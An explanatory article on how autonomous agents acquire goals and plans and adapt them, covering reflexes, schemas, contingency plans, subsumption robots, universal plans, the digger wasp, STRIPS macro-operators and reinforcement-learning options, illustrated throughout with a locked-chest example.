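# Where plans and goals come from in autonomous agents, and how agents adapt plans to their environments

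## Goals, plans and the ways an agent can come by them

An autonomous agent is a system that senses its environment and chooses actions that affect it, without a person directing each step. Examples include animals, self-driving cars and language-model agents, which act in steps by using software tools and reading the results. Agents differ in how much they work out before they act: some respond directly to what they sense, some run through stored sequences of actions, and some form a plan and follow it. They also differ in whether they internally represent the outcome their behaviour brings about. Researchers in AI planning, robotics, psychology and AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue what their designers intend) have asked where plans and goals come from and how they change when the surroundings change. These researchers share only some of their vocabulary, and they often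 use the same word for different things.

### Agent, environment and world model

The environment is whatever the agent interacts with. In *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, Sifakis (2026) distinguishes the agent from its environment by who chooses the action. A self-driving car controls its speed and steering, while other drivers, pedestrians and the weather change its situation whatever it does. Sifakis also counts the agent's own hardware and software as part of its internal environment, since a car has to monitor its battery much as it monitors the road.

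A policy is a rule that determines an agent's next action from its situation. It can be a lookup table, a trained neural network or a program that plans afresh at every step. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) formally defines the environment as a set of states, a set of actions, and a transition function *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*), the probability that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s*′. The agent is a policy that takes the history so far and a goal, and returns an action.

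An agent uses a world model to predict the results of actions it has not yet taken. Richens and colleagues define a world model as an approximation of the transition function with bounded error. A record of the current state (the door is shut, the light is off) is not a world model, because it does not predict what an action would do.

Not every agent needs such a model. For agents whose goals all concern the very next state, Richens and colleagues construct a policy that is optimal whatever the transition probabilities are, so nobody could recover the probabilities from it. They also prove that if an agent reliably achieves goals several steps deep, its policy must contain enough information to reconstruct the transition probabilities approximately. Both proofs assume a finite environment that the agent observes completely, and neither shows that an agent uses the information to plan.

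### Goals and plans

Holton, Niv and O'Reilly, in *The adaptive value of stubborn goals*, define goals as mental representations of desired future outcomes that guide sustained behaviour, and they distinguish a goal from the actions that serve it. For example, a cook who drives to another shop because the usual one has run out of pasta sheets has changed the means but still has the goal of making lasagne.

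AI researchers have tended to define goals by states. In *Deterministic Autonomous Systems*, Covrigaru and Lindsay (1991) start from a definition by the AI pioneer Allen Newell and write a goal as a pair consisting of the system's current state and a set of final states that does not include it. Reaching any final state ends the goal. They point out that this excludes goals of staying in a state. When a mother asks her child to do the dishes, the child has what they call an achievable goal, which ends when the sink is empty. A maid whose butler tells her to make sure there are always clean dishes in the cabinets has a homeostatic goal, which never ends, because she must start work again whenever the dishes run low. Drives resemble homeostatic goals in that they are built-in tendencies to keep some internal quantity, such as energy, near a set level.

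A system has some goals when it starts running and acquires others later. According to Covrigaru and Lindsay, a deterministic system can acquire later goals only from outside input, such as a command, or by constructing subgoals, which are goals it adopts because reaching them helps it reach another goal. On this view, even a goal that looks new results from the system's initial structure and what has happened to the system since.

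A plan is a representation of future actions, formed by the agent or someone on its behalf, that guides those actions. A designer can write a plan for the agent, or the agent can copy one, remember one that worked before, or devise a new one on the spot.

A goal is explicit if the agent represents the outcome and uses it to choose actions. It is implicit if the agent's behaviour serves the outcome but nothing in the agent represents it. A heating controller that switches the heater on when the room is cold and off when it is warm has the implicit goal of keeping the room comfortable. Its rule contains only a present condition and a switch setting, so if an electrician connects the switch to an air conditioner by mistake, the controller will cool a cold room and go on cooling it. A route planner has an explicit goal, because it stores a destination and uses a map to compare ways of getting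 there. If a road is closed on the map, the planner produces a different route to the same place.

Real thermostats have a somewhat explicit goal, because they store a set temperature. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) treats this setpoint as a minimal mandate, but notes that the device only compares the current temperature with it. The thermostat never uses the setpoint to choose among possible actions by their predicted results, so its goal is closer to implicit.

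In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) regard the ability to combine goals flexibly with new knowledge as perhaps the hallmark of goal-directed behaviour. Psychologists test for it in animals by letting a rat learn where the water is in a maze and then moving the water. If the rat soon stops running to the old place, that is evidence that it represents a goal, but if it keeps running there, it may be acting from habit.

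Behaviour alone can mislead us about an agent's goals, though. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes an agent in a small simulated world where a key opens a door on the way to the target. The agent succeeded every time. When the door was removed and the key was useless, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs. (The paper calls the useless key an "implicit goal", which is a different use of the term.) Either a mistaken subgoal or a mere tendency to collect keys would produce this behaviour. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) goes further and argues that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively, whether from behaviour or from a network's internal activity. This objection has little force against a route planner, because its programmer can point to the stored destination and replace it, but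 it is much harder to answer for a trained network, whose goal nobody wrote down.

### A locked chest

Suppose an agent finds a locked chest with a key and a hammer beside it. It could deal with the chest in three ways.

A reflex links a sensed condition directly to an action, without predicting the result. For example, an agent might turn the key whenever a chest is in view. A schema stores several actions that run as one unit, such as "take key, walk to chest, turn key", along with the conditions under which it applies and its usual result. A contingency plan has branches, so later actions depend on what the agent observes on the way. For example, the agent might try the key, then use the hammer if the chest stays shut.

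| Form | What the agent stores | What happens with a broken lock |
|---|---|---|
| Reflex | One condition (chest in view) and one action (turn key) | The chest stays in view, so the agent keeps turning the key |
| Schema | Three actions in order, a starting condition (shut chest, key within reach) and the usual result (open chest) | The agent completes the sequence and the chest stays shut; the schema contains nothing else to try |
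| Contingency plan | Two courses of action, a test for choosing between them (is the chest open?) and a marker of the step reached | The agent tries the key, sees that the chest is still shut and picks up the hammer |

The reflex takes little computation because it depends mostly on the agent's surroundings. It works only if the agent is already standing at the lock with the key in its hand, and the agent would keep turning the key after the chest had opened. The schema also covers the approach. Because it includes a usual result, an agent that can compare this with the actual result can detect a failure, but it must get its next step from outside the schema.

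Whoever writes the contingency plan must foresee that the lock may fail and know that a hammer can open the chest. This requires a world model, but the agent that carries out the plan need not have one. If a designer writes both branches, the agent only has to check whether the lid has opened and keep track of its step in the plan. The plan covers only the failures its planner foresaw. If the hammer's handle snaps, the agent has no instructions to follow unless it also has the goal and a world model and can make a new plan.

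Two reflexes with one bit of memory could produce the same movements: if the chest is shut and the key has not been tried, turn the key; if the chest is shut and the key has been tried, swing the hammer. The difference shows when the agent learns, for example, that the chest contains a glass vase that it is supposed to fetch intact. An agent that represents this goal and can predict what a hammer does to glass will drop the hammer step, while the reflexes will still smash the vase if the key fails.

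Abel and Ho explain why combining behaviours can't replace combining the goals first. They imagine a rat that has two good routes to a big cheese, one past a small blue cheese and the other past a small pink one. If the rat averages the two routes, it may walk straight to the big cheese and miss both small ones. If it combines the goals before looking for a route, it can collect all three.

### Three timescales of adaptation

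Now let broken locks become common. Behaviour can adapt to them at three speeds.

An agent whose key won't open a chest can come to use a hammer instead through selection, learning or revision. Selection is the slowest. No single agent changes, but those that keep turning the key leave fewer offspring, or their designer replaces them with a model that uses a hammer. Learning happens within one agent's lifetime. After failing to open several chests, the agent reaches for the hammer first, and it does so again the next week. Revision happens during a single task, when an agent gives up on the key for the chest in front of it, though it may start with the key again the next day.

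The philosopher Daniel Dennett arranged similar differences as a tower, which Godfrey-Smith (2018) examines and partly criticises in *Towers and Trees in Cognitive Evolution*. Dennett's Darwinian creatures adapt only through mutation and natural selection. Skinnerian creatures also learn by trial and error. Popperian creatures can also test options internally and discard bad ones before acting. Godfrey-Smith cautions that adjusting behaviour is not the same as learning. An animal that pulls back from a shock has adjusted its behaviour on the spot, but it has learned only if it responds differently in a similar situation later.

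Where training falls among these timescales depends on whether the network's parameters keep changing after release. If developers freeze them before release, training is roughly like evolution for an animal, because it ends before the agent starts work. If the parameters change during use, those changes are lifetime learning. A language-model agent with frozen parameters can still change course during a task, because it reads the result of each step before choosing the next.

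Much of this training is reinforcement learning (RL), which makes actions more likely when higher reward follows them. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes a cycle in which the agent observes the state, applies an action, and then observes the next state and a reward, which is a single number. Over many cycles, the learning algorithm adjusts the policy to increase the expected total reward, usually giving later rewards less weight. *Computational models of learning and synaptic plasticity* (2024) explains that RL differs from supervised learning because the reward only scores the agent's behaviour, whereas a supervised learner receives an explicit target. An agent rewarded whenever a chest opens must therefore try turning the key before it can learn to do so. In model-free RL, the agent learns its policy directly from such experience. *Agentic Large Language Models*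 (2026) also outlines model-based RL, in which the agent learns a model of the environment as well and uses it to improve the policy.

The reward defines the task, and textbooks commonly say that it defines the agent's goal too. But nothing in the cycle requires the agent to represent either the reward or an open chest, so a trained agent may work toward the goal without representing it.

Rewards cannot express every goal either. Abel and Ho restate a 2021 theorem about the usual kind of reward, which depends only on the latest step. According to the theorem, policies in any finite environment can be divided into acceptable and unacceptable ones in a way that no such reward can enforce by giving every acceptable policy a higher value than every unacceptable one. For example, suppose an agent must use the same tool on two chests in a row, and nothing at the second chest records which tool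 it used on the first. Using the key or the hammer earns *k*₁ or *h*₁ on the first chest, and *k*₂ or *h*₂ on the second. The acceptable totals are *k*₁ + *k*₂ and *h*₁ + *h*₂, and the unacceptable ones are *k*₁ + *h*₂ and *h*₁ + *k*₂. The two pairs have the same sum, so the acceptable totals cannot both be higher than both unacceptable ones.

Trial and error is also wasteful when an agent could learn what to do by watching. Godfrey-Smith gives the example of an animal that sees the wind shake fruit from a branch. An animal that only learns associations will expect fruit when the wind blows, but one that understands that shaking makes the fruit fall can shake the branch itself, without first having done so by accident. Alex Taylor and colleagues gave New Caledonian crows a puzzle box that posed the same problem. The crows repeated actions that had brought them food but, unlike two-year-old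 children, did not work out the new action.

Copying also saves effort, but its advantage shrinks as more agents do it. In a model by Alan Rogers that Godfrey-Smith describes, blind imitators spread through a population of trial-and-error learners because they avoid the effort of learning. As imitators become common, more of them copy other imitators, and their behaviour goes out of date when the environment changes. The population settles into a mix of the two types, with average fitness no higher than it was with learners alone.

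### Several forms in one agent

Animal evolution only weakly supports the idea that every agent acquires reflexes, schemas and plans in that order. On the evidence Godfrey-Smith reviews, animals that learn from the consequences of their actions also learn simple associations between events, while many animals learn only the associations. Beyond that point, the sequence branches into a network. Bees can apparently map their surroundings, handle abstract relations such as "larger than" and imitate in a limited way, without a rich notion of cause. Octopuses may map and imitate but have little use for abstraction. Godfrey-Smith offers this picture tentatively, since it rests partly on the fact that nobody has yet found certain abilities in some of these animals.

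Engineers combine the forms on purpose. *DiPRA* (2009) presents an agent with two layers, one containing beliefs, plans and goals and the other containing schemas for action in the immediate situation. The paper tests the agent in a simulated game of guards and thieves. The agent plans ahead of time and settles the details of each action during execution. An agent at the chest could work the same way. It follows its branching plan, the first branch triggers the key schema, and a reflex pulls its hand back if the lid falls. The designer may have built in the reflex, the agent may have learned the schema through practice, and it may have made the plan only a minute ago.

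## Reflexes that serve a goal without representing it

Reflexes that each do little can together carry out a task with several steps. Engineers write such sets of reflexes as condition-action rules, each pairing something the agent can sense with something it can do. Several conditions often hold at once, so the agent also needs arbitration, a way to choose which rule to follow. The simplest method is a fixed order of priority.

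### Six rules for the chest

Suppose a small wheeled robot has to open a locked chest and can always see the chest and the key. Its designer gives it six rules. At every moment, the robot follows the highest-priority rule whose condition holds.

1. If the chest is open, stand still.
2. If the key is in the hand and the chest is within reach, turn the key in the lock.
3. If the key is lying within reach, pick it up.
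4. If a wall is close ahead, turn aside.
5. If the key is in the hand, roll towards the chest.
6. Otherwise, roll towards the key.

At the start only rule 6 applies, so the robot rolls towards the key. If it comes close to a wall, rule 4 briefly takes over. Once the key is within reach, rule 3 makes the robot pick it up. Rule 5 then takes the robot to the chest, rule 2 makes it turn the key, and rule 1 makes it stop. Each action tends to create the condition for the next one, so the robot follows this sequence even though the designer did not store it anywhere.

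The robot also recovers easily from accidents. If a child knocks the key out of its hand halfway to the chest, rule 5 no longer applies, and the robot goes back for the key without recording that anything went wrong. But the rules have to be in the right order of priority. If rule 5 stood above rule 2, the robot would push against the chest with the key in its hand and never turn the key. A long wall could also trap the robot, because rule 5 would keep turning it back toward the chest each time rule 4 turned it aside.

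Opening the chest is an implicit goal of this robot. Rule 1 tests whether the chest is open, but the robot never uses that test to work out which action would open it.

Robots of this kind are often called reactive, though the word has more than one meaning. *An Architecture For Intelligent Reactive Systems* (Kaelbling, 1987) applies it to any system that responds to changes in its environment as they happen. A robot that plans could be reactive in this sense if it keeps checking whether its operations are having their intended effects, while one that follows a program without checking is not.

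### Layers that override one another

*On Three-Layer Architectures* (Gat, 1998) reports that most researchers in the mid-1980s divided a robot's control system into sensing, planning and execution. A robot could not work until all three parts did. *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot* (Brooks, 1986) divided the system by behaviour instead. Brooks built a complete robot that could only avoid objects, tested it thoroughly, and then added layers without altering the first.

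The lowest layer, level 0, keeps the robot from touching anything. It treats every point the sonar detects as exerting a force that pushes the robot away and falls with the square of the distance. It then adds up these forces. If the total is large enough, a module called Runaway sends the robot in the resulting direction. Another module halts the robot when something is straight ahead.

Level 1 makes the robot wander. One module picks a new heading about every ten seconds, and another, called Avoid, combines it with level 0's pushes away from obstacles. The resulting course usually goes around obstacles in roughly the chosen direction. Avoid's command then replaces the one from level 0's Runaway module for a fixed time, which Brooks calls suppression. If Avoid sends nothing more, Runaway's commands get through again, so the robot still keeps clear of obstacles when the higher layer is slow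 or fails.

Brooks tested the layers on a real robot in a laboratory and a machine room. With level 0 alone, the robot found an empty space and stayed there until something approached, and two people could herd it through doors or between rows of disk drives. With level 1 added, it set off in random directions. Level 2 searches for a corridor of free space and steers the robot along it instead of in a random direction. The robot then usually headed for the most distant point in the room, and it still got there after people walked in front of it.

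Sometimes a sonar error put the target behind a wall. The pull of the target and the push of the wall then cancelled out, and the robot stopped. A module that monitored whether the robot was idle then started a new search for a corridor, which got the robot moving again.

Level 2 does contain a limited explicit goal, because it stores an angle and a distance to travel and compares them with the robot's movements. Brooks also listed higher levels, up to level 7, that would build maps, plan routes and form plans for changing the world. He had finished only levels 0 and 1 and part of level 2, so his results show that a robot can wander safely and cross a room without planning, but not how many of the higher levels the same method could achieve.

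### Pengi and the universal plan

Agre and Chapman (1987), in *Pengi*, accepted that people often make plans, but argued that people also improvise, deciding from moment to moment what to do, and that planning rests on this improvisation. Their program Pengi plays the video game Pengo. The player steers a penguin through a maze of ice blocks while bees chase it, and both the penguin and the bees can kick blocks to make them slide (Spector, *Situated Activity*). Pengi plays without building plans or an explicit model of the maze. It identifies things by their role in what the penguin is doing, such as "the bee that is chasing me", without tracking which bee that is, so one rule covers every bee that might chase the penguin.

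Schoppers (1987), in *Universal Plans for Reactive Robots in Unpredictable Environments*, kept the planner but had it finish its work before the robot started. His planner uses descriptions of what each action requires and changes to compute a response to every situation that could arise on the way to a goal. He called the result a universal plan. The robot looks up its current situation in the plan and performs the matching action, so it already has a response if a baby knocks over its tower of blocks.

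In *Universal Planning* (1989), Ginsberg objected that such a plan would be far too large. With *n* independent yes-or-no sensors, there are 2ⁿ possible situations. Ten sensors give 1,024 situations, twenty give about a million, and a hundred give more than 10³⁰.

A robot does not have to store the table row by row, because a circuit of logic gates can cover many situations at once. Ginsberg therefore compared the number of possible plans with the number of possible circuits. If an agent with *n* sensors can switch each of *a* actions on or off in every situation, there are 2ᵃ raised to the power 2ⁿ universal plans. In a circuit of *g* gates, each gate has two inputs and is one of 16 types, and each of the 2*g* + *a* connections can start from any gate or sensor. This allows at most 16ᵍ(*g* + *n*)²ᵍ⁺ᵃ circuits. If there are fewer circuits than plans, some plans have no circuit of that size.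 For a single action, the limit on circuits reaches the number of plans at about 31,000 gates with 20 sensors and about 20 million with 30. Ginsberg put the growth at the order of 2ⁿ, while the formula gives slightly slower but still exponential growth.

His example was stacking nine lettered blocks to spell "fruitcake". The blocks can be in more than 9! (362,880) arrangements, and a universal plan needs an action for each. He also doubted that the stored responses would be sensible. If a baby keeps moving the first block while a person fetches the second, the person might carry both blocks together or shut the baby in the bathroom, and the choice may depend on whose baby it is.

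Chapman (1989), in *Penguins Can Make Cake*, replied that the counting argument would also rule out vision, because the number of possible images grows exponentially with the number of pixels. The argument concerns arbitrary functions, but real tasks have structure that a small circuit can exploit. An agent can also keep a little memory, which the table does not allow for. Pengi has such memory in its visual system and can respond differently to the same sensor readings, so Chapman denied that it was reactive.

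To make the point he wrote Blockhead, a program that copies a stack of lettered blocks. Its circuit has 152 gates, and it works by moving a handful of markers around the scene:

- It puts one marker on the bottom block of the stack it has to copy.
- It finds another block with the same letter and puts a second marker there.
- It runs a third marker up from that block to the top of whatever is lying on it, and moves the top block to the table until the wanted block is clear.
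- It puts the wanted block on the new stack, moves the first marker up one block and starts again, stopping when that marker reaches empty space.

Chapman ran Blockhead with 45 blocks, which can be arranged in about 10⁵⁶ ways, and says that it acts correctly in all of them. The circuit can stay small because Blockhead ignores nearly everything about the scene. When it clears a block, for example, it doesn't matter which blocks were on top.

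But much of the computation happens outside the 152 gates. Finding a block with a given letter counts as one operation of the visual system, and the program read the blocks' positions from stored data, not from an image. Ginsberg had already complained that the AI researcher Nils Nilsson solved the fruitcake problem only by adding sensors designed for it, such as one that reports how much of the word is finished. Chapman argues that his markers are general tools, similar to abilities psychologists have found in human vision, and that only reading letters is specific to the task.

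Later work supports Ginsberg about planning problems in general. Jonsson, Haslum and Bäckström proved in *Towards Efficient Universal Planning* (2000) that universal plans whose size and running time grow only polynomially with the problem cannot be complete, even in a weak sense, unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses, which complexity theorists think very unlikely. *On the Size of Reactive Plans* (1996) points out that removing either limit removes the difficulty. With unlimited space the agent can store the whole table, and with unlimited time it can run a planner at every step.

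These proofs don't count against Blockhead, because its task is much more regular than planning problems in general. Richens and colleagues proved that agents which reliably reach distant goals must contain information about how the world works. Blockhead doesn't contradict that theorem, which concerns agents that can take on many different goals, because Blockhead only copies stacks. By the end of the debate, the two sides held similar views. Ginsberg conceded that fixed responses suit a video game and that planning for all reasonably likely contingencies is practical. Chapman admitted that Pengi fails in some new situations and that many tasks do require plans.

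### The digger wasp

Animals have innate routines of several movements as well as single reflexes. Ethologists, who study animal behaviour, call such a routine a fixed action pattern if a particular stimulus triggers it and it then runs to completion in much the same form every time. Few of these patterns are completely fixed. A fruit fly, for example, lays an egg through repeated cycles of digging and pushing. *Flexible neural control of transition points within the egg-laying behavioral sequence* (2023) reports that the fly adjusts these cycles to the firmness of the ground and stops once the egg is out.

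The best-known example is the digger wasp *Sphex*. The female leaves a paralysed cricket at the entrance of her burrow, goes in, comes out and drags the cricket inside. If someone moves the cricket a few inches while she is in the burrow, she brings it back to the entrance and goes in again without it. In the popular version, she will repeat this forever if the cricket is moved each time. The philosopher Daniel Dennett and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter made the wasp a standard illustration of behaviour that looks intelligent but is purely mechanical.

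*The Sphex story* (Keijzer, 2013) traced the anecdote to the French naturalist Henri Fabre, who in 1879 reported moving one wasp's cricket forty times with the same result. But Fabre also described another colony, where the wasps soon dragged the cricket straight in, some after two or three trials. George and Elizabeth Peckham tested an American *Sphex*, which dragged its prey straight in on the fifth attempt. A popular science book of 1931 reported both Fabre's forty repetitions and the Peckhams' result. The engineer Dean Wooldridge apparently took the story from that book but left out the Peckhams' result in his 1963 account, which cognitive scientists then copied.

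In 1985, Jane Brockmann published the most systematic test that Keijzer found. She moved the prey of 31 wasps to as many as 15 positions each. Twelve wasps repeated the visit all 15 times, ten broke the loop by dragging the prey in, five gave up looking for it, and four did not finish for other reasons. The repetition is therefore real and common, but it is not rare for a wasp to escape it. Brockmann also thought the repetition was useful, because prey that a wasp pulls in from the wrong position can get stuck in the burrow.

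These wasps can also remember a good deal. One related species keeps several nests at once, and a single inspection of a nest determines how many caterpillars the wasp brings to it for the rest of that day. *An 'instinct for learning'* (2023) describes how *Sphex* walks and circles around a new nest before flying off. This routine is innate, but it lets the wasp learn the nest's surroundings.

### Whose goal a reflex serves

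Reflexes can come from evolution, from a designer's analysis or from a planner that computes them in advance. Learning also produces habits, which resemble reflexes. The wasp's routine serves the survival of her offspring because wasps with less effective routines left fewer descendants, and nobody had to represent that outcome for this to happen. Brooks, by contrast, had an explicit goal for his robot and worked out which reflexes would achieve it, but the goal was only implicit in the robot itself.

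Schoppers's planner has an explicit goal too, but the finished plan contains only responses. If the owner later wants the blocks in a different order, the robot cannot adapt its responses, so the planner has to compute new ones.

An agent's reflex can also serve someone else. People herded Brooks's robot where they liked by using its obstacle avoidance. Meeden (1994), in *Towards Planning*, retells a case from the zoologist Donald Griffin about an assassin bug that hunts termites. The bug glues bits of termite nest to its body as camouflage, catches a termite at the nest opening and sucks it empty. It then jiggles the empty skin in the opening. Termites normally recover food by eating their dead, so another termite seizes the skin, and the bug pulls that termite out and eats it too. One bug caught 31 termites this way.

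Griffin took such elaborate behaviour as a sign that an animal may be planning, but Meeden thought it suggested that much simpler mechanisms can produce behaviour that looks planned.

### From reacting to planning

Meeden argues that the ability to plan developed out of reactive control. She looked for early forms of planning in small neural networks that steered a simulation of carbot, a wheeled robot. The robot had to alternate between driving towards a light in the corner of a pen and driving away from it. Each network received the sensor readings and a copy of its own internal activity from the previous step, which gave it a short-term memory. Most also received a signal indicating the current goal. Reinforcement learning rewarded the networks for changes in brightness that suited the goal and punished them for hitting walls.

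In one experiment she trained five networks without the goal signal. Two of them developed an internal unit whose activity peaked when the robot reached the light, so they had formed their own marker of success. But the rewards depended on the current goal, so the networks still received information about it during training.

Meeden then gave the simulated robot sonar and recorded a network's internal activity each time it achieved a goal. These patterns, which she called protoplans, reflected the manoeuvres that had led to the goal. She stored them in a memory that returned a suitable protoplan for the current sensor readings and goal, and trained new networks that received protoplans in place of the goal signal. In tests, networks given only sensor readings were punished for 57.0% of their actions, those also given the goal signal for 12.9%, and those given protoplans instead for 13.9%.

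This comparison cannot show that protoplans contain more than the goal, since the memory used the current goal to retrieve them. Meeden also found that networks with protoplans took about 81,000 steps on average to reach a set standard, compared with about 115,000 for those with the goal signal, but the difference was statistically significant only after she left out one slow network.

Meeden got better evidence by altering the protoplans directly. One network made its robot zigzag towards the light when a simple curve would have taken it into a wall. When Meeden held one value in the protoplan steady, the zigzag disappeared, and the robot came close to the wall and had to back away. The protoplan was therefore controlling when the robot changed direction. It was closer to a learned cue than to a plan, because it did not set out a series of future actions or predict their results. The experiments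 show that training for immediate reactions can leave a network with internal states that help guide later behaviour, but none of Meeden's networks compared possible courses of action before moving.

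## Schemas that store several actions as one unit

An agent that has worked out how to open one chest can store the actions together as a schema and run them as a unit on the next chest. A schema lists the actions and specifies when they will work. Meeden's protoplans did neither, although they reflected the manoeuvres that had led to a goal. To build a schema, the agent must find out what the sequence depends on, so that it can use the sequence in a new place. It must also decide which sequences are worth keeping.

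### Piaget's infants and Drescher's program

The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget used the word schema for a pattern of action that an infant can repeat and apply to new things. A newborn sucks whatever touches its lips and closes its hand on whatever touches its palm. Over the following months these patterns combine, and the infant starts to grasp things it sees and bring them to its mouth. In Piaget's account, a child first tries an existing schema on a new object and alters the schema if it fails. A child who can pick up a rattle with one hand, for example, has to change the movement to pick up a large ball.

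Gary Drescher turned this account into a program in his book *Made-Up Minds* (1991). Each of his schemas has a context, an action and a result. skills.sh's *Schema Mechanism* describes a schema as a reliable pattern that the agent discovers, in which an action taken in a particular context tends to have a particular result. The program controls a simulated infant with a hand, a simple eye and a few objects within reach. It starts with one blank schema for each basic action, such as moving the hand left, and has to fill in the context and the result from experience.

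The program looks for results first. For each thing the infant can sense, it compares how often that thing becomes true after the action with how often it becomes true without the action. If the hand touches something after 10% of its moves to the left but at only 1% of other moments, the program creates a new schema with touch as its result, because moving left makes a touch much more likely even though it usually doesn't produce one.

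The program then looks for a context that makes the new schema reliable. It compares how often the schema succeeds when each sensed condition holds and when it does not. If moving left nearly always produces a touch when the eye sees an object just to the left of the hand, the program creates a further schema that includes that condition. Because it splits the work this way, it doesn't have to guess the right context and the right result together.

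Comparing an action with doing nothing filters out coincidences. A clock ticks just as often when the hand is still, so the program does not treat the ticking as an effect of moving the hand. The program can still make mistakes if the agent tends to act just before something that would have happened anyway. An infant that mostly raises its hand when it sees a ball falling may wrongly learn that raising its hand causes the thud.

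Once the program can bring about some result, it can define a composite action for reaching that result from wherever the infant is. It works backwards through its schemas to find chains in which the result of one supplies the context of the next. At each moment it runs the schema that fits the current situation, so "touch the ball" may take two movements from one position and four from another. The program can then use this composite action inside a new schema, as if it were a single movement.

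Drescher also let the program invent conditions that the infant cannot sense. If reaching for a hidden ball sometimes works and sometimes doesn't, and no sensed condition explains the difference, the program creates a new item to stand for the missing condition. That item can come to mean "the ball is still there", even when the eye is looking elsewhere. However, the program ran in a very small world, and it has to keep statistics on every pairing of a schema with a sensed condition, so the bookkeeping grows quickly as the agent learns.

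### Turning a solved plan into a macro-operator

Drescher's program builds its units from many small experiences, but a planner can build one from a single solved problem because it already has the reason for each step of its solution. In *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans* (1972), Fikes, Hart and Nilsson added this ability to STRIPS, a planner that controlled a mobile robot at the Stanford Research Institute.

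For each action, STRIPS lists what must be true beforehand, what the action makes true and what it makes false. It looks for an action that would achieve an unmet part of the goal, then treats that action's requirements as a subgoal. To fetch Box 1 from the next room, STRIPS produces a two-step plan: go through door D1 from room R1 to room R2, then push the box back through D1 into R1.

This plan is hardly worth storing as it stands, because it covers only one box and one door. But replacing every name with a variable would also be a mistake, because some steps may depend on a particular room. If the robot had a special push that worked only from R2 to R1, for example, the first step would always have to end in R2. Fikes and his co-workers therefore gave each occurrence of a name its own variable and had STRIPS repeat its original proof that each action's requirements were met. STRIPS merged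 two variables whenever the proof worked only if they were the same.

In the box example, the proof requires the robot to enter the room where the box is, but not to push the box back to where the robot started. The stored plan therefore covers more cases than the original, because the robot can enter any neighbouring room that contains a box and push the box into any room next to that one. Fikes and colleagues called this generalized plan a MACROP, short for macro-operator, a sequence that the planner can treat as a single action.

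They stored each macro-operator in a triangle table, which records what each step needs and where that comes from. In the table here, for the locked chest, an asterisk marks what the row's action or the goal requires.

| | True at the start | Added by taking the key | Added by walking to the chest | Added by turning the key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the key | Key within reach* | | | |
| Walk to the chest | Path clear* | Key in hand | | |
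| Turn the key | Key fits lock* | Key in hand* | Chest within reach* | |
| Goal | | Key in hand | Chest within reach | Chest open* |

Whether the agent can start at a given step depends on the rectangle formed by that step's row and the rows below it, in the columns to the left of the step's column. Every marked entry in this rectangle must be true. For example, the agent can start by turning the key if the key is in its hand and fits the lock, and the chest is within reach. It can start by walking if the key is in its hand and fits the lock, and the path is clear.

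PLANEX, the program that carries out the plans, checks the table from the bottom up after every action. If the chest is already open, PLANEX stops. Otherwise it looks for the latest step from which the rest of the plan would work, and calls the planner only if there is none. If a child knocks the key out of the agent's hand at the chest, PLANEX goes back to taking the key but then skips the walk, because the chest is still within reach.

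The six reflexes for the chest would recover in much the same way, but their designer had to work out the conditions and the order of priority by hand, whereas PLANEX gets both from the table. The table and the reflexes also share a weakness. If the lock is broken but the agent's model still contains the fact that the key fits, the agent will keep turning the key. Fikes and colleagues recognised that the system ought to correct its description of an action that repeatedly fails, but they had no method for doing it.

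Variables made execution more flexible. In one experiment the robot was on its way through a second room to a third when it found a box blocking the door. PLANEX found another way to fill in the variables, and sent the robot through a fourth room instead. (Later planners repaired stored plans in more elaborate ways.)

STRIPS could also use part of a macro-operator in a new plan. It selected the result it needed and dropped every step that did not contribute to that result. In one example, this reduced a seven-step plan to three steps.

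Fikes and colleagues tested STRIPS on five problems in an environment of seven rooms. Without stored plans, the fourth problem took 14 minutes 9 seconds and a search of 51 nodes, the points the planner considered on its way to a solution. With plans stored from the earlier problems, it took 4 minutes 37 seconds and nine nodes. Stored plans saved little time on the third problem, which took 6 minutes 34 seconds with them and 7 minutes 3 seconds without. STRIPS could not solve the fifth problem without stored plans, but with them it found a plan of 11 actions in about nine minutes. The experimenters designed the sequence to show the different uses of stored plans, so these times indicate how much reuse can save when an earlier plan fits, but not how often an earlier plan will fit a new problem.

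More than fifty years after the original paper, dillonzchen reports in a blog post of the same name, *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans*, that two of the method's ideas can still produce policies that beat the state of the art in planning. One is replacing particular objects with variables, and the other is reasoning backwards from the goal to what must hold before each action.

### Options

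A macro-operator lists actions in a fixed order, even if PLANEX can skip or repeat some of them. Reinforcement learning has a more flexible unit, the option, which Richard Sutton, Doina Precup and Satinder Singh introduced in 1999. An option consists of:

- a set of states in which the agent may start it;
- an internal policy, which chooses actions while the option is running;
- a stopping rule, which gives the probability β(*s*) that the option ends on reaching state *s*.

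The agent may start the option "open the chest with the key" whenever it can see a shut chest and a key. The internal policy has the agent fetch the key, go to the chest, and turn the key. The option stops when the chest is open, or perhaps after several failed turns if the state includes a count of them. Because the policy chooses each action from the current state, the agent can walk around a chair that was not there yesterday. An ordinary action is an option that always stops after one step.

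To choose between options, the agent needs to know how much reward each will lead to. Options take different lengths of time, so the calculation has to discount rewards by the number of steps and not by the number of choices. If option *o* starts in state *s*, runs for *k* steps and ends in state *s*′, its value under the best later choices is

*Q*(*s*, *o*) = E[*r*₁ + γ*r*₂ + … + γᵏ⁻¹*r*ₖ + γᵏ max *Q*(*s*′, *o*′)]

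Here *r*₁ to *r*ₖ are the rewards the agent receives while the option runs, and γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The maximum is over all options *o*′ available in *s*′, and E is the average over all possible outcomes, including how long the option takes.

Suppose γ is 0.9 and opening a chest earns a reward of 10. Leaving aside what comes afterwards, an option that opens a chest on its third step is worth 0.9² × 10 = 8.1, and an option that opens a more distant chest on its tenth step is worth 0.9⁹ × 10 ≈ 3.9. Whatever the agent does next also counts for less after the longer option, because the equation multiplies it by 0.9¹⁰ instead of 0.9³. If the agent discounted once per option, it would wrongly value the two options equally.

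A designer can supply the options, or the agent can learn each option's internal policy from a separate reward for reaching some useful state, such as having the key in its hand. The agent can use the equation to choose among the options it has, but not to pick which useful states to reward.

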